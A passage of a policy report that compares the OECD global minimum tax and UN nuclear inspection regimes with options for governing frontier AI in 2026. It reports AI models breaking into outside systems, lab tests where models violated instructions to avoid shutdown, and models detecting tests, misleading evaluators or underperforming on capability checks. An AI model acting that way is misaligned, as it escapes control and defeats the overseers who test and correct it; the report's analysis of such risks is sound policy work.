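Republicans in Congress threatened to retaliate with a proposal known as Section 899, which would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. The version that the House of Representatives passed would have raised them by up to 20 percentage points. In June 2025 the other G7 countries accepted an exemption in principle, and Congress dropped Section 899. Martínez (2026), in *The OECD “Side-by-Side” Package (Pillar 2)*, calls the resulting deal "a tax peace treaty".

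The Inclusive Framework, which by then had 147 members, announced the details on 5 January 2026. Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, a company is exempt from the parent-country rule and the backstop if its home country has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of 15% on domestic profits and a broad tax on foreign profits, all enacted before 2026. In principle any country could qualify. When the OECD published its list of qualifying countries, the United States was the only one on it, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

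In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges, who work for a group that campaigns against corporate tax avoidance, argue that negotiators designed the tests to match existing American law. They also show why that law is weaker. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at a minimum of 12.6% to 14%, but it combines the profits and taxes from all foreign countries. In their simplified example, a company makes $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the OECD's rules, it owes $15 more for the country where it paid nothing. If the United States also charged 15%, the company would owe only $10 more, because the extra $5 it paid in the first country would count toward the tax due on its profits in the second.

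At the end of 2026 the minimum tax is still operating, and the American exemption is in place. American companies must still pay domestic top-up taxes in host countries that have them. Britain announced a law to apply the exemption from the start of 2026, and the EU planned to treat it as consistent with its existing directive, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* (2026). The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reported that Trump had dropped the threat of retaliation by September. The Inclusive Framework will finish reviewing the arrangement in 2029 and could tighten the tests.

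Commentators disagree about how much damage the exemption does. The accountancy body ICAEW, in *How pillar two survived political shock*, calls the result "not a collapse but an adaptation", since host countries can still collect the tax. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* finds that the exemption has materially weakened the idea behind the backstop, which was to tax low-taxed profits whenever the other rules failed to.

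The worked example suggests the damage could grow. If the company were American and the low-tax country had no domestic top-up tax, no other country could use the OECD's rules to collect the missing €10 million. The United States might tax part of it under its own system, but the company could still pay less tax overall. A country that hosts mostly American companies could therefore attract profits by repealing its top-up tax, which it had little reason to do before. There is no sign yet of a rush to repeal, and governments that have begun to receive the money may be reluctant to give it up. The 2029 review will examine whether profits are moving to countries without a domestic top-up tax.

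### Who writes the tax rules

Developing countries have complained for longer that rich countries dominate the OECD's tax work. The Inclusive Framework gives developing countries seats, but many have few specialists to send to technical negotiations. The American exemption fitted this pattern because the G7 agreed to it in principle before the whole membership settled the terms.

Another grievance was the order in which countries collect the tax. Most multinationals have their headquarters in rich countries, so a system that began with the parent company's country would send most of the revenue there. Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus point out in *Pillar 2* that the domestic top-up tax changed this by letting host countries collect first. The OECD's *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules* presents this as an opportunity for developing countries, but those countries still need to pass the law and have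 officials who can administer it. Milin and Georges add that the more generous treatment of tax incentives in the 2026 package mostly helps rich countries, because its limits depend on payroll and physical assets.

In 2022 the 54 African states, led by Nigeria, proposed the UN General Assembly resolution that led to negotiations on a UN tax convention. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites an estimate that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. Rich countries lose far more money, but their losses equal only 9% of their health budgets.

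UN negotiators are working on the convention and two protocols. One protocol covers taxes on cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other covers tax disputes. The negotiators opened their sixth session in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and have until September 2027 to send final texts to the General Assembly. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States were among the few countries that voted against the terms for the talks. The United States has said it will reject the outcome, and objects that the negotiators have moved away from consensus.

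Majority voting at the UN gives poorer countries more influence over the text, but it can't make the countries with the most multinational headquarters sign. Consensus at the OECD produced an agreement those countries could accept, and later an exemption for the most powerful of them. Many governments are now using both forums. Members of the Inclusive Framework have asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, even though the UN is negotiating on the same subject.

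### Could an AI agreement enforce itself?

Countries that agreed on safety rules for frontier AI could refuse to buy AI services from developers whose governments did not apply the rules. They could also refuse to sell those developers chips, as some governments already do for military reasons. A government would then gain less business by being lax, and the group could act without its consent. This is the most attractive feature of the minimum tax, and the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol worked similarly.

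But a country makes money by collecting a top-up tax and loses sales by refusing to sell chips, so every member would prefer that the others do the refusing. Members could instead charge a levy on the services of developers that break the rules. The revenue would give members a reason to enforce the levy, but a rich developer could pay it and keep training a dangerous model.

The minimum tax also takes away nearly everything that a low-tax country offers a company, because the benefit is money saved on tax. Closing markets to a country's AI would take away less, because much of the benefit of advanced AI stays at home. In a made-up example, a government that lets its developers skip safety tests gains 10 units from extra foreign sales and 10 from having better AI for its own economy and armed forces. If other countries close their markets, it loses the sales but keeps the better AI. Refusing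 to sell it chips could reduce that capability too, but only if it can't make or smuggle them. Even then, the chips it already has would keep working. Closing markets would do even less to a developer that gives its model weights away, since it has few sales to lose.

AI risk would also be harder to measure. Tax officials can calculate a company's tax rate from its accounts, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape control. Countries could limit the compute used in training, which is easier to measure, but a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

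The minimum tax can also work despite long delays. Companies filed their first returns in 2026, for profits they made in 2024. If a company underpays, a government can find the error years later and collect the money with interest. Nobody can retrieve an AI system that has escaped, so the penalty in the compliance condition could come too late unless exporters withheld chips until they had seen a developer's safeguards.

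An exemption for the most powerful member would do much more damage in AI than it has in tax. When American companies pay less tax, governments lose revenue, but they can still collect from other companies. The United States has many of the leading AI developers, including those whose models broke into outside systems in 2026, so exempting them would leave much of the danger uncovered. Other countries would also find it hard to threaten the United States with the loss of chips that American companies design.

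A side-by-side arrangement for AI could still be useful if the tests were strict. The United States could keep its own laws, and other countries could accept them as equivalent after checking that they protect equally well against loss of control. The tax negotiations suggest that the United States would push for tests that its existing laws already pass.

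## The UN Security Council and nuclear inspection

Unlike the OECD, the UN Security Council can coerce states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Governments have tried to contain nuclear weapons through the UN for 80 years, and their record is evidence of how a similar system might work for frontier AI.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a UN Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. On 14 June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed giving an international authority control of the whole field of atomic energy.

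*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech published by Atomic Archive, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium, run the plants that turned it into bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. International ownership would make inspection simpler because anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the law, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

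Baruch started from the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. He wanted penalties as well. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, so he insisted that the permanent members give up their veto over penalties in atomic matters.

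The United States promised to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones. In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

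The Baruch Plan failed partly because of its terms. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. But better terms might not have saved it. Stalin followed the talks closely, according to Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, although he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up that programme, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American bombs either.

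A more hopeful lesson is that most of the governments involved were willing to hand a strategic technology to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied the period from 1944 to 1951 and found that such radical schemes can win broad support. However, the world had just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, and the break-ins of 2026, though alarming, were far less destructive.

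### How nuclear inspection works

Governments settled for something weaker. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the UN system that promotes nuclear power and checks that countries do not use it to make weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. These five are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Every other member of the treaty gives up nuclear weapons, accepts inspection and has a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

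Inspection begins when each country without nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check them much as auditors check the stock in a warehouse. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 519 kg, they need to find out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or whether someone has removed it.

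The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise its share from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3% to 5% in most reactor fuel and about 90% in weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material could go straight into a bomb, and within a year if it would need further enrichment.

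Accounting alone cannot achieve this at big plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear within the margin of error, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 on-site checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

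None of this would reveal a plant that a country had never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Most countries have accepted it, but the NPT does not require them to.

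If inspectors find a problem they can't resolve, they report it to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the Board's 35 seats (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No country has a veto on the Board, so a majority can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Council can then declare a threat to peace and impose sanctions or authorise force. Inspectors can therefore find a violation, and the Board can confirm it, over a great power's objections, but any permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions or force.

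The system has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, and IAEA inspectors then checked its records. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries never wanted the bomb or relied on an ally that had it.

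### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate.

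North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003, which the NPT allows on three months' notice. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb and more than 13 years after the Board first reported it to the Council.

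The Council then tightened the sanctions repeatedly as North Korea carried out five more tests. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most North Korean exports and limited the country's oil imports. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018, but it kept its nuclear weapons. The research institute SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50.

Cooperation among the permanent members broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia began buying North Korean shells and missiles, in breach of sanctions it had voted for. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions and was investigating those purchases. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to renew the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date, but the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so Russia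 could end it with a veto. Eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, have since set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

### Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the NPT. The IAEA investigated, and its Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010.

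The pressure helped produce a deal in 2015 between Iran and six countries: Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material and accept extensive monitoring. In return it got relief from sanctions.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously violating it, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return. Diplomats called this arrangement snapback.

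The deal broke down because the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). About 42 kg of uranium at 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten.

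On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. But Israel started bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026), and the United States joined in later. The inspectors have never seen the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

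The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also caused the IAEA to lose track of the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation later that month. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, and UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia and China refuse to recognise them. Inspectors went back to some undamaged sites that autumn, but another war began in February 2026.

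On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again, with China, Niger and Russia against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto further sanctions. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. Iranian members of parliament are debating whether Iran should leave the NPT.

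Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) that the attacks have made safe access impossible and that the IAEA has never shown that Iran diverted any material. Nobody can inspect a site while it is under attack, but Iran could at least report in writing where its uranium is, and it hasn't done so. The Board also doesn't need proof of diversion, because Iran's inspection agreement allows it to act if inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted.

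Other governments may still conclude that building nuclear weapons is safer than staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Iran was attacked while it was a member and had no bomb, and North Korea was not attacked after it left and built bombs.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council has also made rules for every country. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private smuggling network. The NPT barely covered private smugglers. Negotiating a new treaty would have taken years, so the Council unanimously passed resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 instead.

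Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. States must also guard the materials and control exports. The resolution took effect at once, without parliamentary ratification. Some governments objected that 15 countries were making law for the other 176 then in the UN. Almost all states have since filed at least one report on what they have done. A committee collects the reports and arranges help for countries that ask, but enforcement is weak and there are no set penalties.

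To contain AI, the Council could similarly require every state to make developers protect their model weights, isolate dangerous tests from the internet and report escapes. The permanent members might well agree, because none of them wants criminals or terrorists to obtain a dangerous model. Such a resolution would set a minimum standard everywhere much faster than a treaty. But it would do little about the race between the United States and China, since resolution 1540 passed partly because it did not restrict the permanent members' own weapons.

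### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI would eventually need an organisation like the IAEA, and many researchers have made similar proposals. Most of these proposals rely on a comparison between computer chips and bomb material.

The comparison holds in several ways. Advanced AI chips are expensive, and their supply chain is even more concentrated than that of nuclear fuel. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could account for chips as they do for uranium, by checking that the chips a company has bought are still in its buildings or have been destroyed.

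Deciding how many chips count as a significant quantity would be harder. For illustration, suppose a treaty covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A developer would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to a third every year, about 1,070 chips could achieve it in the same time after three years. The IAEA has been able to keep its 8 kg limit for plutonium for decades, but an AI agency would have to revise its limit constantly and search for ever smaller sites.

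Accounting also works for uranium because a kilogram can be in only one place. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the original is still there and the inventory looks the same as before. Missiles could destroy a data centre, but as with Iran's uranium, the attackers might not know what had been moved out before the strike.

Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart for AI than for nuclear material. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that might escape control, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were computing. That could expose commercial and military secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected proposed checks for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no inspectors, and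 it failed to detect a large secret Soviet programme that defectors eventually exposed.

The Council held meetings on AI in 2026, but the United States and China can veto any order to their own developers. This political objection is the most serious one. Because of the veto, the compliance condition must also include the probability that the Council will impose the penalty. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of violations and the penalty is 15, but the Council agrees to impose it only a third of the time. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × ⅓ × 15 = 4.5, which would not deter a state that expects to gain 10 by cheating. A permanent member can veto any penalty against itself, so its expected penalty is zero regardless of how many violations inspectors detect.

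Snapback would help with some countries. States could agree beforehand that exporters will stop selling chips to a violator as soon as inspectors report it, unless the Council votes otherwise. Permanent members friendly to the violator could not veto the embargo, though they might ignore it, as Russia and China ignore the restored sanctions on Iran. Agreeing in advance would also save time, since the Council took more than four years to impose sanctions on Iran after the exiles' revelations.

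The agreements that limited the great powers' nuclear weapons did not depend on the Security Council. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other. START I let each side station inspectors permanently at certain sites to check any vehicle or container big enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty. These mutual inspections are a closer precedent for monitoring American and Chinese data centres than the IAEA's inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. Each side complied because the other could respond in kind. But Russia halted inspections in 2022, and the last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

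### Haves and have-nots

The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, which has caused resentment from the start. India refused to join and later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Even so, North Korea is the only country to have left the NPT, and most members seem to prefer an unequal treaty to having neighbours with nuclear weapons.

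Countries might be less willing to accept limits on AI than on nuclear weapons if the treaty let today's leading developers continue and required everyone else to stop. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but without advanced AI it might fall behind in medicine, industry and defence, and would have to depend on the countries that have the technology. Hatz reports that critics already make this objection to proposals for a club of advanced states that would control the supply of chips.

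Wasil and colleagues suggest offering the benefits of safe AI to countries that join, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear medicine and power. The offer could be generous, because giving another country access to an existing model costs far less than building it a reactor. But the supplier could cut off access at any time, so countries would want guarantees.

The alternative is a limit that applies to every country, including the United States and China. Countries without frontier AI would have much less reason to call that unfair. But as in 1946, the countries in the lead would have to give up an advantage before they could be sure their rivals had done the same.

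## The UN's work on advanced AI

Since 2024, the UN's members have set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly conference where any government can speak. The panel and conference have given a say to countries with no frontier AI of their own, but neither can stop a developer from training or releasing a model. The members have not tried to set up inspections for AI like those for nuclear programs.

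### From the Global Digital Compact to two new bodies

The American government used to sponsor the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 it proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. China proposed another in July, on helping poorer countries develop AI. That September the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it.

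Member states needed another 11 months to agree on the details. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI, which leaves a gap, because a model an army is testing could escape as easily as a company's.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. The United Nations (2025) announced an open call for nominations, and Secretary-General António Guterres chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. No more than two members may share a nationality. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and most other countries represented have one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who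 won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The General Assembly had to approve Guterres's list, and by then the American position had changed. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Two American scientists serve on it anyway, because members do not represent their governments.

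The obvious model for the Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. This is slow, but it makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later. The AI Panel's members, by contrast, decide on their own text, so governments cannot weaken it but have not accepted it either.

### What the Panel found about loss of control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It also found growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which models did so to avoid being shut down.

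They also gave reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Developers are giving agents more independence, so people check fewer of their actions. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and can mislead the testers, so a model could behave well during testing and differently in use. Developers also reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, because better models would help build still better ones. That would make loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to supervise systems that could outwit them.

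The 2026 break-ins support part of this account. The Panel had advised evaluators to test a model together with its tools and surroundings, and a faulty set-up around the model let Claude reach the internet. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so the incidents add little to the evidence that models deceive their overseers.

The Panel did not estimate how likely loss of control is. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said only that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which does not mean that such harm is likely. Nobody has figures for frontier AI comparable to the crash rates that engineers can calculate for aircraft. The Panel's members agreed with the report only in broad terms and did not have to endorse every point.

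The Panel describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". If they act now, they may base costly rules on weak evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, it may come too late. Annual reports are a slow way to supply that evidence. A study cited by the Panel found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow to between three and eight times its starting value between annual reports. The Panel therefore also publishes short briefs between reports, including one in November on testing and other national AI capacity. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

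The Panel's lack of access is probably a bigger weakness than the schedule. It can't require a company to hand over anything. As its members point out, developers design most safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. An IAEA inspector can measure the uranium in a plant, but the Panel can only use what others disclose. For example, its July report could not cover Gemini's break-ins because Google had not yet disclosed them.

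Shared evidence could still change what governments do, because a state that takes the danger seriously has more reason to hold back if its rivals take it seriously too. But the US and Chinese governments most need convincing, and in September President Trump called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). So far, the Panel has probably had more influence on governments with no frontier AI to restrain.

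### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, when the Panel presented its findings. Governments from 170 countries attended, along with companies and campaign groups. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, had earlier counted 118 countries that had no part in the main discussions on governing AI, so the Dialogue seems to have reached most of those left out.

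The co-chairs of the UN's dialogue published a summary of the discussion, but governments did not negotiate any commitments. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-led the discussions on safety. In their Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they support independent testing of new AI systems against agreed thresholds before release, but concentrate on steps that the UN could take immediately.

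They want a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue, because the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them still work separately. They also want a common baseline for safety, drawn from existing texts, including the OECD's AI Principles and the Hiroshima code. A trust fund like the IPCC's would pay for poorer countries to attend. Small groups of countries could also run joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products while several regulators supervise.

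The baseline is the most useful of these ideas. Poorer countries object to the OECD's standards partly because a club of mostly rich states wrote them, and that objection would be much weaker if 170 countries revised and adopted the standards through the UN. But the standards would still be soft law, and a developer that ignored the Hiroshima code could ignore the UN's version too. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

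### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

By September, leading developers were asking governments to restrain them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said AI development needed to slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea. Guterres asked the countries with the most advanced AI to talk to each other and agree on some common limits.

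France then called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, during the General Assembly's yearly gathering of world leaders. Amodei and Altman addressed the meeting, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the Council, as quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

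These companies have something to gain from common rules, because a developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals unless they must slow down too. This interest is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, but it doesn't make their warnings wrong. One would also expect the companies to ask for common rules if each were willing to slow down only if the others did.

The American government turned them down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered other countries a share in the benefits of American technology. The United States may well be protecting its lead. By the Panel's figures, it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, while China has 15%.

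China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming a "petty us-vs-them clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides. He said every country should be free to choose the AI it uses, and urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

Open models have an advantage for poorer countries, because no foreign company or government can cut off a model that runs on a country's own machines. But they are much harder to contain. The United Nations report rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" once the weights are public. The two leading AI powers therefore oppose different parts of what an agreement would need, since the United States rejects the institution and China promotes open release, which no institution could reverse.

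Britain was the most positive of the permanent members. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company leaders' warnings, "We cannot ignore them, because they are right." He promised to make controlling AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes both the United States and China and helped to produce the global minimum tax. But it works by consensus, so either country could hold out for weak standards.

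The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on conflict and new technology. Guterres asked for shared baselines for frontier systems and shared methods to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Any of the five permanent members could veto a binding order, so the Council's meetings have so far mainly shown where each government stands.

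### The Stubb–Støre call

Two days before the September meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal to companies and governments. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
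2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

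On the day of publication, the signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. States outside Europe included Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had signed. By 20 November the number of states had risen to 32, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

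The third request is the most ambitious, but the signers agreed only to "explore" it. They might, for example, set a threshold for when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, or copy itself to outside machines and keep running there. Once a developer's model reached the threshold, governments would meet to decide whether training should continue and under what safeguards. Governments could then respond before an accident, which is what enforcement for AI most needs.

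Finding out that a model has crossed the threshold is harder than calling a meeting about it. The UN Charter already lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, which can meet within hours. The model's developer would normally know first and would have reason to delay the news, since the meeting might stop its work. The developer might not know either, if the model detected the test and performed below its ability. The other two functions therefore depend on verification, the one function that the American and Chinese governments would have to allow inside their own laboratories.

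### Bridgetown and the demands of small states

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend.

At the summit, Guterres proposed a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he wants countries to develop within a year. It would cover safety measures, testing, standards, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that can't carry these out alone. Gill had told reporters before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework as a guide when setting up their own safety institutions.

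Because the framework would be voluntary, governments could realistically agree on it within a year. But this also limits "independent evaluation", because evaluators would have no legal right to enter a laboratory and would need the developer's invitation. Even if governments meet the target, they will have taken 38 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to a voluntary framework, more than twice the 18 months in Gan's scenario of rapid AI progress.

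Besides safety rules, the participants asked for regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's Call to Action urged governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in the Global South. As an example of the gap, Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

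Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models. She said yes to both and argued that the switch should be "a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would protect Barbados from a misbehaving model that its own banks or hospitals had bought. It would not stop an agent attacking from abroad, since that agent would not be using the access Barbados had paid for. Having to pay for damage would at least give developers a reason to be careful. But a court in Bridgetown would struggle to collect from a company in California, and with fewer than 300,000 people, Barbados is too small a market to put much pressure on the company by threatening to shut it out.

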